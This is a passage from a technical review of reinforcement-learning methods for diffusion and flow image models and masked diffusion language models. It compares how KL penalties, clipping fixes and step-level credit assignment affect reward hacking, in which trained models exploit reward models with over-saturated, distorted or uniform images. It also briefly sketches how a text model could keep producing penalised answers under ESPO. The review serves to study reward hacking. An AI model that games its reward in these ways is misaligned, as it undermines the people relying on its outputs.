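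Black and colleagues give no such examples for reward-weighted regression, but they did not test it for over-optimisation. They took the sample images from the last checkpoint before each model began to deteriorate, so the images cannot be used to compare how much the methods deteriorate. Reward-weighted regression was well behind on every task, so the simplest reading is that it optimised the reward less. There is no evidence that treating the image as one action made it resistant to hacking.

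In one comparison, the method that optimised the reward less also produced worse images. Fan and colleagues compared DPOK, their step-by-step method, with one round of reward-weighted training on 20,000 images from the original model. DPOK also trained on 20,000 images, but generated them as it learned. Both methods used ImageReward, a reward model trained on human judgments. On four test prompts, the reward-weighted model had lower ImageReward scores and often produced over-saturated colours. Eight human raters preferred DPOK's images for both quality and fit to the prompt. The fixed training set may explain this result as well as the action unit does.

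### Penalising the path instead of the picture

A KL penalty should ideally measure how far the distribution of finished images has moved from that of the original model. That distribution has no usable formula, so Fan and colleagues penalise the change at every denoising step. They proved that the sum of these changes is an upper bound:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_0 \mid c)\big) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\big)\Big]$$

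Here $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the original model. The right-hand side equals the divergence between whole denoising paths. It exceeds the left-hand side by how much the two models differ in the paths they take to the same image.

Suppose the original model reaches the same picture of a cat by either of two paths, each half the time, and the trained model always takes one of them. The divergence between the finished pictures is 0, but the divergence between paths is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so the model would be penalized for a harmless change. The penalty cannot understate a change in the pictures, because the divergence between paths is always at least as large as the divergence between pictures. For text, the two divergences are equal because the sequence of tokens is the finished response.

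To save computation, DPOK ignores an early step's effect on later penalties, as GRPO does when it puts the penalty in the loss. The update for each step still uses the reward, but it includes only that step's own penalty.

Fan and colleagues tested the penalty on the prompt "A green colored rabbit". The model could produce unnatural shapes and over-saturated colours without the penalty, but with it the model scored well on both ImageReward and the aesthetics predictor, which was not part of the reward. They also trained with the penalty on larger sets of prompts. On 183 varied prompts, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.13 to 0.58 and the aesthetic score from 5.31 to 5.35.

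A short run may not need the penalty. Black and colleagues trained one model on all four of DPOK's test prompts without it. After 20,000 reward evaluations, the model's ImageReward scores were higher than those reported for DPOK, and its pictures still looked good. By 25,000, the aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" had dropped. The two teams used different learning rates, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect, but the results suggest that hacking depends heavily on when training stops.

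### Adding randomness to flow models

Many recent image generators use flow matching. During pretraining, they learn from mixtures of a real image $x_0$ and random noise $x_1$,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

and predict the direction $v = x_1 - x_0$ from the mixture. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise at $t = 1$ and follows its predicted directions back to $t = 0$. Everything after the initial noise is deterministic, so a step has no alternatives whose probabilities training could raise or lower.

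Flow-GRPO makes each step random:

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise, and $\Delta t$ is negative because $t$ runs from 1 to 0. The expression $x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise in the current image. Each step removes more of that noise than usual and replaces it with new noise. In the limit of very small steps, the images at every noise level have the same distribution as before, but each step now samples from a Gaussian with a known mean. GRPO can therefore calculate an importance ratio for each step, and it gives every step the finished image's advantage.

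Liu and colleagues set the noise level to $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, usually with $a = 0.7$. With $a = 0.1$, the model explored too little and learned slowly. Too much noise ruined the images, so they all earned zero reward and training failed.

Training also used only 10 denoising steps, compared with 40 in testing. The ten-step images had visible flaws such as shifted colours and blurred details, but GRPO only needs a comparison of which images in a group are better. Using fewer steps made training more than four times faster with no loss of final reward. Reducing the number to 5 gave no consistent further gain.

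This directly changes the number of actions per episode. It would have been a useful test of whether that number affects hacking, but Liu and colleagues ran it without the KL penalty and report only the training reward. The change also alters the images that the reward model scores during training, so a difference in hacking would have had two possible causes.

### The same reward with and without a KL penalty

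Flow-GRPO trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards in its main experiments. GenEval uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects. The text reward measures how accurately a sign in the image shows the requested words. PickScore is a reward model trained on human choices between images.

To look for hacking, Liu and colleagues generated images from a separate set of prompts and scored them with measures they had not used in training. The table shows two of these measures: DeQA, which detects distortion and damaged textures, and ImageReward.

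| Training | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval, KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text, KL penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore, no KL penalty | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore, KL penalty | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

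The two GenEval runs reached the same task score, but only the run without the penalty damaged the images. Both runs used the same action unit, so it cannot explain the difference. The penalised model also didn't hack less merely because it had learned less, since its task score was just as high.

Liu and colleagues found that runs with a KL penalty eventually reached the same reward as runs without one and produced better images. The penalised runs took longer to train, and some prompts still produced hacks. The result conflicts with earlier evidence, cited by Black and colleagues, that a KL penalty may do no more than stop training early.

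The PickScore rows show how easily average scores can miss a hack. Image quality looks fine without the penalty, but the table doesn't measure variety, and the model had settled on a single style, drawing nearly the same picture from different starting noise.

The penalty is also far from uniform across steps. Substituting Flow-GRPO's choice of $\sigma_t$ into its formula for the penalty gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{|\Delta t|}{2}\Big(\frac{a}{2} + \frac{1}{a}\Big)^2\, \frac{1-t}{t}\;\lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

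where $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's prediction. The same change in the predicted direction costs 81 times as much at $t = 0.1$, when the image is nearly finished, as at $t = 0.9$, when it is almost pure noise. The model can therefore change its early steps much more cheaply than its late ones.

### When clipping stops working

Clipping is supposed to stop an update from making a rewarded action much more likely all at once. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, argue that it often fails to do this in flow models. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the old and new predicted means at a step, measured in standard deviations of the noise added there. The importance ratio $\rho_t$ then satisfies

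$$\log \rho_t = -\frac{d_t^2}{2} - d_t z$$

where $z$ is a standard normal random number. The average of $\log\rho_t$ is below zero, and both its average and its spread depend on the step. For the same change in predicted direction, $d_t$ is nine times as large at $t = 0.1$ as at $t = 0.9$, so a single clipping limit is tight for some steps and loose for others.

Wang and colleagues also report that the average ratio falls below 1. The expected value of an exact ratio is 1, because a few large values balance the many small ones. A likely reason for the discrepancy is an approximation in the calculation, such as averaging the log-probabilities of an image's values instead of summing them. Suppose $d_t = 4$ and the image has 10,000 values. The averaged log-ratio then has a mean of −0.0008 and a standard deviation of 0.0004. With clipping limits 0.0001 on either side of 1, about 96% of samples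 fall below the lower limit and about 1% rise above the upper one.

Only the upper clipping limit on the probability ratio restrains updates towards images with a positive advantage. If ratios rarely reach that limit, training keeps reinforcing whatever scored well, including any exploit. In Flow-GRPO runs, Wang and colleagues found no clipping at the upper limit at any denoising step. Clipping at the lower limit was common only at the last denoising step.

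GRPO-Guard removes the shift and rescales what remains:

$$\log \hat\rho_t = \sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\,\Big(\log \rho_t + \frac{d_t^2}{2}\Big)$$

It also reweights the steps, because gradient size had varied about twentyfold between them. The new weights reduced this variation to about 2.5-fold. Clipping then occurred about equally at both limits at every step.

The experiments tested this on Flow-GRPO and on DanceGRPO, a similar method that adds the same amount of noise at every step. Neither used a KL penalty. The "gold score" is the average of three reward models not used in training, scaled so that the original image model scores 1.

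| Training method and reward | Task score, standard | Task score, GRPO-Guard | Gold score, standard | Gold score, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Flow-GRPO, text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Flow-GRPO, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| DanceGRPO, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| DanceGRPO, text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

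GRPO-Guard had the higher gold score in every row, at nearly the same task score. Under standard training with the text reward, the lettering grew until little else was left in the image. Under standard training with PickScore, the gold score rose above the original model's, but faces became almost identical and bodies lost their normal proportions. People who compared 100 pairs of images on each of the GenEval and text tasks also preferred GRPO-Guard's image quality.

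The comparison is partly confounded because GRPO-Guard used a lower learning rate and a much narrower clipping range, which the rescaled ratios required. A separate experiment on the text task added the changes one at a time. Removing the shift in the ratios slowed the fall in the gold score considerably, and equalising their spread slowed it further, although the task score then rose a little more slowly.

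The same experiment also tested the step weights from another method, TempFlow-GRPO. With these weights, the task score rose much faster, but the gold score also began to fall much earlier. All of these runs treated each denoising step as one action and gave one reward at the end, but the timing of hacking still depended on how strongly training updated each step.

The gold score on GenEval still fell to 0.89 after Wang and colleagues repaired the faulty clipping, so they overstate their results when they call it the root cause of the hacking they observed. Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty had reached the same GenEval score as GRPO-Guard, but its ImageReward rose above the starting value, while GRPO-Guard's fell from 1.06 to 0.87. The two teams used different test prompts, so the comparison is rough, but the KL penalty seems to have protected image quality better on that task.

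The supplement to *GRPO-Guard*, however, reports a further test on the text task in which adding a KL penalty to Flow-GRPO greatly slowed learning. GRPO-Guard learned faster, and combining it with the penalty gave a higher gold score than combining the penalty with standard clipping. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that better clipping cannot remove hacks that come from the reward model's mistakes.

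### Grouping steps into chunks

Between one step and the whole path lie groups of consecutive steps. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization*, treat each group, or chunk, as one action. Their method, GCPO, gives chunk $j$ with $m_j$ steps the importance ratio

$$\rho_j = \Big(\prod_{t \in \text{chunk } j} \rho_t\Big)^{1/m_j}$$

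and clips the chunk as a whole. This is the same geometric mean that GSPO uses for a whole answer. By default, GCPO chooses the boundaries by how quickly the noisy image is changing, so that steps with similar behaviour stay together.

The motivation is that some of the denoising steps that produce a good image can be bad. Luo and colleagues rated individual steps with a model that judges unfinished images. Of the steps it rated as better, 37% belonged to images with a worse final reward, and of the steps it rated as worse, 44% belonged to images with a better final reward.

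GCPO does not correct this directly, because every chunk still receives the advantage of the finished image. If all chunks have the same length, the first update after sampling is identical to the step-level one, since every ratio is 1 and each step has the same weight. Only later updates differ, because the two methods compute and clip the ratios differently. If chunk lengths vary, each step in a shorter chunk also gets more weight.

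Luo and colleagues trained FLUX.1 Dev, a flow model, to maximise HPSv3, another reward model based on human preferences. The paths had 16 steps.

| Action | HPSv3 after training |
|---|---|
| Original model | 13.804 |
| One step (DanceGRPO) | 15.080 |
| Chunks of 2 steps | 15.115 |
| Chunks of 4 steps | 15.078 |
| Chunks of 8 steps | 15.173 |
| All 16 steps | 15.142 |
| Chunks of varying length | 15.236 |

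Chunks of four steps did not beat single steps, although the paper concludes that chunks consistently do. The score also doesn't rise or fall steadily with chunk size. Going from one denoising step per action to the whole denoising path per action changed the score by 0.06, while training raised it by about 1.3. The table doesn't report variation between runs, so the differences among the fixed chunk sizes could be noise.

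These are scores on the reward that training maximised, so they do not show which action unit leads to more hacking. ImageReward, which was not used in training, rose slightly more with varying chunks (1.147) than with single steps (1.141), which is evidence against severe hacking. But during evaluation the trained model performed only the first 30 of 50 denoising steps, and the original model performed the rest. Luo and colleagues chose this procedure because it reduces reward hacking, so the scores may not reflect damage that the trained model would have done in the last 20 steps.

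In the human evaluation, ten reviewers chose the best of three images for each of 40 prompts. They picked an image from one of the two GCPO versions 72.5% of the time, only slightly more than the 67% expected from choosing at random.

The other GCPO version trains more often on high-noise steps, which set the picture's overall layout. It raised the HPSv3 score further, to 15.373, but sometimes damaged the picture's structure. In one case, it left out the black loafers that the prompt had asked for. Training only on the noisiest chunks raised the reward quickly but became unstable after about 60 updates. These results are consistent with over-optimisation of the early steps, though Luo and colleagues did not measure it.

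### Where the reward model is unreliable

*GARDO* (2025) attributes hacking to the reward rather than the update. A learned reward model is most reliable on images like those it was trained on, and training can move the image model away from these toward images that the reward model overrates. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to images whose reward is uncertain, leaving the others free to improve. It also updates the reference model during training so that the penalty does not tie the image model to its starting point. Good images that differ from the rest of their group receive extra credit.

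This account is compatible with GRPO-Guard's, since weak clipping lets the model learn to exploit errors in the reward faster. If the reward captured everything people wanted, weak clipping might still make training unstable, but it could not make the reward rise while quality fell.

In Flow-GRPO's GenEval experiments, the reward comes from fixed rules applied to detected objects and does not score image quality. Quality can collapse even when the detector makes no mistakes, because a distorted picture with the right number of giraffes still earns the reward. A method that looks for uncertain rewards could miss this case, whereas an ordinary KL penalty discourages the distortion whether or not the reward is certain.

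Researchers greatly changed the amount of hacking by adding a KL penalty, repairing the clipping or reweighting the steps, while keeping one action per denoising step. The evidence therefore doesn't point to the size of the action as the main cause.

### Diffusion models that write text

Masked diffusion language models raise the same choice for text. They start with every token of the answer hidden. At each denoising step, the model predicts all the hidden tokens, keeps some of those predictions and leaves the other tokens hidden for later steps. One step can fill in several tokens, so a step, a token and a whole answer are three different units.

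Suppose the answer is "17", with one token per digit. When both digits are hidden, the model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.5. Once one correct digit is visible, it gives the other a probability of 0.9. Filling the digits one at a time produces "17" with a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Filling both in one step lowers this to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because the model chooses them independently. The probability of an answer depends on the path, as it does for images. Even if the model fills only one token per step, it can fill a twelve-token answer in about 479 million orders.

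Methods for these models differ mainly in how they deal with this problem:

- TraceRL, from *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2025), trains on the order in which the model actually filled in the tokens. It can merge neighbouring steps to save computation, and it uses a value function to give tokens different advantages.
- *MDPO* (2025) treats denoising as a series of decisions and trains the model on the partly filled answers that it meets in use. Because the model predicts a complete answer at every step, a checker can also score the intermediate predictions.
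- DiSPO, from *Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), returns to a partly filled answer, samples several ways to complete it and compares their scores. It then updates only the tokens filled in at that point.
- *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) treats the whole answer as one action. Its method is called ESPO, like the unrelated one by Sheng and colleagues, and replaces the answer's unknown probability with a lower bound.

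ESPO's use of a lower bound resembles reward-weighted regression, but ESPO also has to make bad answers less likely. Raising the bound raises the minimum possible value of an answer's true probability, but lowering it can leave that probability unchanged. A model could therefore, in principle, keep producing a penalised answer by a path that the bound represents poorly.

The main results for all four methods are accuracies on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, programming and number puzzles. These results show which methods learn faster or score higher, but they do not test for reward hacking. To test for it, researchers would need to train copies of the same model with tokens, steps or whole answers as actions, using a checker with a known flaw, and compare the copies at equal reward.

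## Diffusion models: scoring and training individual denoising steps

DDPO and Flow-GRPO give every denoising step the same credit, based on the finished image. A step that damaged the image gets full credit if later steps repaired it. Several newer papers propose methods that estimate what each step contributed, and some argue that equal credit is itself a cause of reward hacking.

### Scoring an unfinished image

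Image reward models learn from clean images, so their scores for noisy images are unreliable. One solution is to train a critic, a second network that takes the noisy image and predicts the reward of the finished one. The critic plays the same role as the value function in PPO, and it has to keep training as the image model changes.

The other solution is to finish the picture and score the result. A flow model's ordinary sampler is deterministic, so each noisy image leads to exactly one finished image, which an existing reward model can score. The quickest way to finish is a single jump,

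$$\hat x_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$$

Predicting the clean image from a noisy one in a single step estimates the average of all the clean images that the noisy one could have come from. If a noisy shape could become a dog facing left or a dog facing right, the estimate blends the two. Several smaller steps give a sharper picture but take more computation.

Let $R_t$ be the score of the image completed from $x_t$, with steps counted down from $T$ to 0. The reward gain of the step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ is

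$$\Delta R_t = R_{t-1} - R_t$$

Suppose an image takes three denoising steps, and the estimates are 0.4 at the start, then 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. The gains are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.3, which add up to 0.5, the overall change from 0.4 to 0.9, because the intermediate estimates cancel. Summing the estimates instead would favour images that score well early, much as summing step scores favours padding in text.

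| Step | Own gain | Own and later gains | Final reward for every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.3 | +0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second | −0.1 | +0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.9 |

### Own gain or all later gains

The choice between the first two columns affects the training objective. The gains from a step and all later steps add up to $R_0 - R_t$, the final reward minus an estimate that depends only on the state before the step. That estimate is a baseline, so even an inaccurate one gives the same average update as using the final reward alone.

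A step's own gain gives the same average update only if $R_t$ equals the average final reward of images that continue from $x_t$. A deterministic completion instead gives the score of a single image. Suppose one version of a step leads to a deterministic completion that scores 0.7 and random continuations that also average 0.7, while another leads to a deterministic completion that scores 0.6 and random continuations that average 0.8. The step's own gain favours the first version, although the second leads to better images during training. This is only partly a defect, because users normally get images from the deterministic sampler.

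Training still rewards a denoising step for preparing for a high final score, even when the step is credited only with its own gain, because $R_{t-1}$ already depends on how the finished image turns out. The same is true of frozen-model rollouts for agents.

*DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) credits each step only with its own gain. It runs all the remaining steps to complete each image, then compares a step's gain with the gains of the other images in the group at the same step. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) also credits each step only with its own gain. Its method, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, completes images in five steps and starts every image in a group from the same noise, so that differences in reward come only from the denoising. Adding later gains, discounted by 5% per step, did not significantly improve training.

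DenseGRPO divides the gains at each step by that step's standard deviation, while Stepwise-Flow-GRPO uses one standard deviation for all steps. If the standard deviation is 0.10 at an early step and 0.01 at a late one, DenseGRPO gives both steps equal weight, while Stepwise-Flow-GRPO gives the early step ten times as much. Savani and colleagues found that scaling each step separately slowed training but led to a similar final reward.

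*Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents TP-GRPO, which mixes the two kinds of credit. An ordinary step gets its own gain. A "turning point", where the reward starts moving in the direction of the overall change after moving against it, gets the sum of its own gain and all later gains. If the estimates are 0.5, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.9, the second step reverses the initial fall and gets 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 instead of 0.05. The first step of a path also gets this sum if its own gain has the same sign as the overall change. In the table's example, TP-GRPO would therefore give the three steps +0.5, −0.1 and +0.3.

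This rule uses the outcome of later steps to decide which credit a step gets, so it can exaggerate the step's effect. Suppose a first step gains 0.1 and the later steps are equally likely to add 0.3 or lose 0.3. If they add 0.3, the first step gets credit for the overall change of 0.4. If they lose 0.3, the overall change is negative, so the first step keeps its own gain of 0.1. Its average credit is 0.25, which is 2.5 times its own gain. The rule exaggerates the effect of harmful steps in the same way.

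### An early claim about final-image rewards

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, argued that rewarding only the finished image ignores the step-by-step nature of denoising and so encourages over-optimisation. Their method, TDPO, trains a critic $\hat R_\phi$ to predict the final reward from a noisy image. The critic reuses the reward model's image encoder and adds a small network with five layers. Each step then gets the credit

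$$R(x_0, c) - \hat R_\phi(x_t, c)$$

Zhang and colleagues call this a temporal reward, but the only reward in the formula is still the one for the finished image. The critic's prediction serves as a baseline, so TDPO credits each step with the gains from that step and later ones, and the average update is the same as when using the final reward alone. Better results from TDPO would therefore not show that final-image rewards cause over-optimisation.

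TDPO also updates the model more often than the usual DDPO set-up, and each update uses samples from a single denoising step. A variant, TDPO-R, reinitialises the critic's active neurons (those that respond to its inputs) every ten rounds of training, on the theory that they have overfitted to early training data. Resetting the inactive neurons instead made over-optimisation worse, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that inactive neurons restrain the critic.

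| | DDPO-2 | DDPO-100 | TDPO | TDPO-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates per round | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Samples grouped by denoising step | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Critic | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neuron resets | No | No | No | Every 10 rounds |

The TDPO paper trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one reward, such as the aesthetics predictor, and scored its images with another, such as ImageReward. It plotted the test score against the training reward, so the methods can be compared at the same training reward, which most studies of reward hacking don't allow. In this comparison, TDPO had higher test scores than either version of DDPO, and TDPO-R had higher scores still. The same pattern held for eight animals that were not in the training prompts. When all the methods had reached an aesthetic score of about 7, DDPO tended to produce similar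 sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for sharks and fish.

DDPO-100 over-optimised more than DDPO-2, although both gave every step equal credit. Update frequency, learning rate or both must therefore affect hacking. TDPO and DDPO-100 have the same update frequency and learning rate, but TDPO adds both the critic and the new grouping of samples. Only the comparison between TDPO and TDPO-R tests a single change, the resets, and they do not affect which steps get credit for the reward.

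A later comparison contradicts part of the result. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until the aesthetic score was about 6. TDPO without resets then scored 0.68 on ImageReward, while DDPO scored 0.90. TDPO's images were also less varied, with an average perceptual difference of 0.517, compared with 0.601 for DDPO. TDPO did better on PickScore and on three statistical measures of image detail. The two papers used different base models and target scores, but TDPO's advantage does not seem reliable.

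### More reward, with some loss of quality

Deng and colleagues compared DenseGRPO with Flow-GRPO on the same three tasks, with equally strong KL penalties. The training reward did not include DeQA, which measures image quality, or ImageReward.

| Training reward | Method | Score on that reward | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| GenEval | DenseGRPO | 0.97 | 3.83 | 1.02 |
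| Text accuracy | Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| Text accuracy | DenseGRPO | 0.95 | 4.02 | 0.91 |
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |
| PickScore | DenseGRPO | 24.64 | 4.06 | 1.41 |

On every task, DenseGRPO scored higher on the training reward and lower on DeQA. With PickScore the evidence is mixed, because ImageReward and the aesthetic score rose while DeQA fell. Deng and colleagues acknowledge "slight reward hacking in parts of tasks". They suggest that more precise feedback helps the model learn and may also help it overfit to the reward model.

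Part of the extra hacking may come from more optimisation, since the table compares the methods after equal training, not at equal reward. DenseGRPO also changed how much randomness each step adds. At Flow-GRPO's usual noise level, every sampled path had a negative gain at one late step, so the added noise nearly always made the picture worse there. Deng and colleagues therefore tuned the noise separately for each step before training, raising it slightly where positive and negative gains were about equally common and lowering it elsewhere. The tuned model moved somewhat further from the original than Flow-GRPO did. With the original noise level, DenseGRPO still reached a higher PickScore than Flow-GRPO, so the new credit rule helped by itself. The DeQA and ImageReward results come only from the version with both changes.

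The results depended heavily on the accuracy of the estimates. When Deng and colleagues completed each image in a single jump, training reached a lower PickScore than Flow-GRPO, which uses only the final reward. This is probably because the reward model scores blurred estimates inaccurately, and crediting each step with only its own gain passes those errors directly into the update. More completion steps gave better results but took longer. Twenty training steps needed 11 GPU hours with one completion step, 13 with two and 19 with all the remaining steps.

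This choice mattered less in experiments by Savani and colleagues, where completing images in two, five or eight steps made little difference to the reward.

The Stepwise-Flow-GRPO paper's main result is that its method reached a given reward in a third to half as many training iterations as Flow-GRPO. Each iteration took longer because the method has to complete and score every intermediate image. Generation took 1.8 times as long with PickScore and 3.8 times as long with ImageReward, but the paper reports that training still converged in 20–40% less time overall. Flow-GRPO also became unstable in two settings where Stepwise-Flow-GRPO kept improving, one with a large vision-language model as the reward and one with a mixture of text accuracy and PickScore.

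There is less evidence about hacking. After training on PickScore, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO scored 0.71 on GenEval and Flow-GRPO scored 0.68, both above the original model's 0.63. With a different sampling setting, both methods scored 0.60. These results are evidence against a loss of accuracy on object counts and positions, but GenEval does not measure image quality or variety. Savani and colleagues judged artefacts only by looking at sample images.

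In a longer run trained directly on GenEval, their method reached 0.87. They compare this with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO, but Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 in its own paper, so the lower figure probably comes from an earlier point in its training. The comparison may be evidence of faster learning, but not of a higher final score.

### Does equal credit cause hacking?

The SGPO method in *Explore or Converge?* is based on the argument that equal credit causes hacking. Yan and colleagues say that repeating one reward across consecutive steps lets a model find shortcuts that raise its accumulated reward without improving the image. But every image has the same number of steps, so repeating the final reward 50 times multiplies every image's total by 50 and doesn't change how the images rank.

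Savani and colleagues argue instead that equal credit reinforces early mistakes whenever later steps correct them. This happens in individual samples, but over many samples a mistake that usually lowers the final reward gets below-average credit, so training makes it less common. If later steps always correct the mistake, the final image is no worse. Equal credit therefore makes learning noisier and slower, but it does not create a new incentive to exploit the reward.

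Tong and colleagues provide the most useful test because they ran several credit rules with their own code. They tested TempFlow-GRPO's branching method without its other features. This method adds randomness at a single step, completes each branch without further randomness and compares the final rewards, so any differences must come from that step. They also tested two versions of TP-GRPO, the stricter of which accepts a turning point only if the reward keeps moving in the same direction afterwards.

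| Training reward | Method | Score on that reward | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 0.967 | 3.86 | 0.88 |
| GenEval | TempFlow-GRPO branching | 0.970 | 3.40 | 0.86 |
| GenEval | TP-GRPO | 0.971 | 3.96 | 0.93 |
| GenEval | TP-GRPO, strict | 0.973 | 3.98 | 0.87 |
| Text accuracy | Flow-GRPO | 0.958 | 3.46 | 0.69 |
| Text accuracy | TempFlow-GRPO branching | 0.969 | 2.76 | 0.63 |
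| Text accuracy | TP-GRPO | 0.972 | 3.25 | 0.64 |
| Text accuracy | TP-GRPO, strict | 0.965 | 3.48 | 0.74 |
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 24.02 | 3.97 | 1.39 |
| PickScore | TempFlow-GRPO branching | 24.45 | 3.86 | 1.38 |
| PickScore | TP-GRPO | 24.73 | 3.96 | 1.37 |
| PickScore | TP-GRPO, strict | 24.67 | 3.99 | 1.44 |

The two methods with step-specific credit had different effects on image quality, although both should have protected it if equal credit caused hacking. On GenEval, branching scored almost the same as Flow-GRPO on the training reward but far lower on DeQA. Strict TP-GRPO scored slightly higher than Flow-GRPO on DeQA in all three tasks, so step-specific credit does not necessarily damage images.

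Tong and colleagues report no sign of hacking in TP-GRPO's images, but their text results give some reason for doubt. The original model had a DeQA score of 3.83, and every method trained on text accuracy scored well below that. The looser version of TP-GRPO had a higher text score than Flow-GRPO but lower DeQA and ImageReward scores.

Flow-GRPO's results on the text task also depend heavily on settings other than credit assignment. It gave every denoising step equal credit in both sets of results, but lost 0.37 points of DeQA in Tong and colleagues' experiments and only 0.01 in the results listed by Deng and colleagues. Tong and colleagues used a KL penalty with a hundredth of the weight. The penalty may not explain the whole gap, because they also trained to a higher text score and may have used a different version of the scorer. On the other two tasks, the weak penalty did not visibly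 lower Flow-GRPO's DeQA score.

### Training only some of the steps

A different approach is to leave some steps out of training or give them another goal. SGPO divides denoising into three stages. It finds the boundaries from the amount of noise left and from how quickly the predicted image's match to the prompt is changing. Each stage has its own reward:

- In the early stage, the model gets a reward for moving away from the initial noise, $\lambda_t\lVert x_t - x_T\rVert^2$, where $\lambda_t$ grows as the noise fades.
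- In the middle stage, it gets the final image's reward plus a bonus for large changes in the predicted image, as long as the match to the prompt improves.
- In the late stage, it loses reward for departing from the image that the original model produces for the same prompt.

At an aesthetic score of about 6, SGPO's images were more varied than DDPO's and scored higher on ImageReward (1.00 compared with 0.90). SGPO's Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far a set of images lies from a reference set, was 49, compared with 95 for DDPO. The results omit this distance for the original model, probably because its own images were the reference set. If so, the late-stage reward directly trains SGPO to do well on this measure. That reward also acts much like a KL penalty, which can reduce hacking without dividing denoising into stages.

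Yan and colleagues tested parts of the method in a separate experiment, with PickScore as the training reward. The Inception Score is higher for images that are recognisable and varied.

| Version | Aesthetic score | Inception Score | Hours to reach the target PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without stages | 5.31 | 21.91 | 10.41 |
| Exploration bonus in every stage | 5.67 | 22.59 | 8.02 |
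| Middle-stage reward only | 5.73 | 22.61 | 8.95 |
| Early and middle | 5.77 | 23.49 | 6.81 |
| Middle and late | 5.73 | 22.19 | 7.69 |
| All three stages | 5.81 | 23.92 | 6.59 |

An exploration bonus in every stage did almost as well as the middle-stage reward alone, so much of the improvement over the baseline seems to come from the bonus rather than from restricting the final reward to the middle stage. The early-stage reward improved the Inception Score more. No version kept the ordinary final reward and changed only which steps received it, so the experiment does not test the claim about equal credit.

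AdaScope comes closer to that change. In *Do Less, Achieve More*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), much the same team, train only a window of steps in the middle, which opens once the predicted image's match to the prompt stops fluctuating and closes once the predicted reward stops improving. They argue that early images are too chaotic for the final reward to be informative, while late training mostly overfits small details. The abstract reports 66% better performance and a 59% cut in computation, but the introduction says computation falls to 59%, a cut of 41%. The steps inside the window still share the final reward equally, so any reduction in hacking would come from the choice of steps and not from finer credit assignment.

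Other researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion about early steps. Savani and colleagues measured the largest gains there, and they describe another method, Granular-GRPO, which trains only the first 8 of 16 steps. Tong and colleagues got better results from training on 8 of 10 steps than on all 10, which they attribute to the last one or two steps having little effect. Performance dropped sharply when they trained on only 4.

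The two groups may disagree because they judge early steps differently. SGPO and AdaScope predict the finished picture in a single jump. At high noise this prediction is blurry, so its match to the prompt can fluctuate even when a step is settling the layout. Savani and colleagues complete the picture in five steps, which should give a more reliable estimate. Neither method shows whether training a step leads to hacking, because a step with a large effect on the reward could be improving the picture or exploiting a flaw in the reward.

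### Different steps, different exploits?

Denoising settles broad structure first and fine detail last. Savani and colleagues explain this with the strength of the image relative to the noise at each spatial frequency $k$, where high frequencies correspond to fine detail:

$$\mathrm{SNR}_t(k) = \Big(\frac{1-t}{t}\Big)^2 \frac{1}{|k|^{\alpha}}$$

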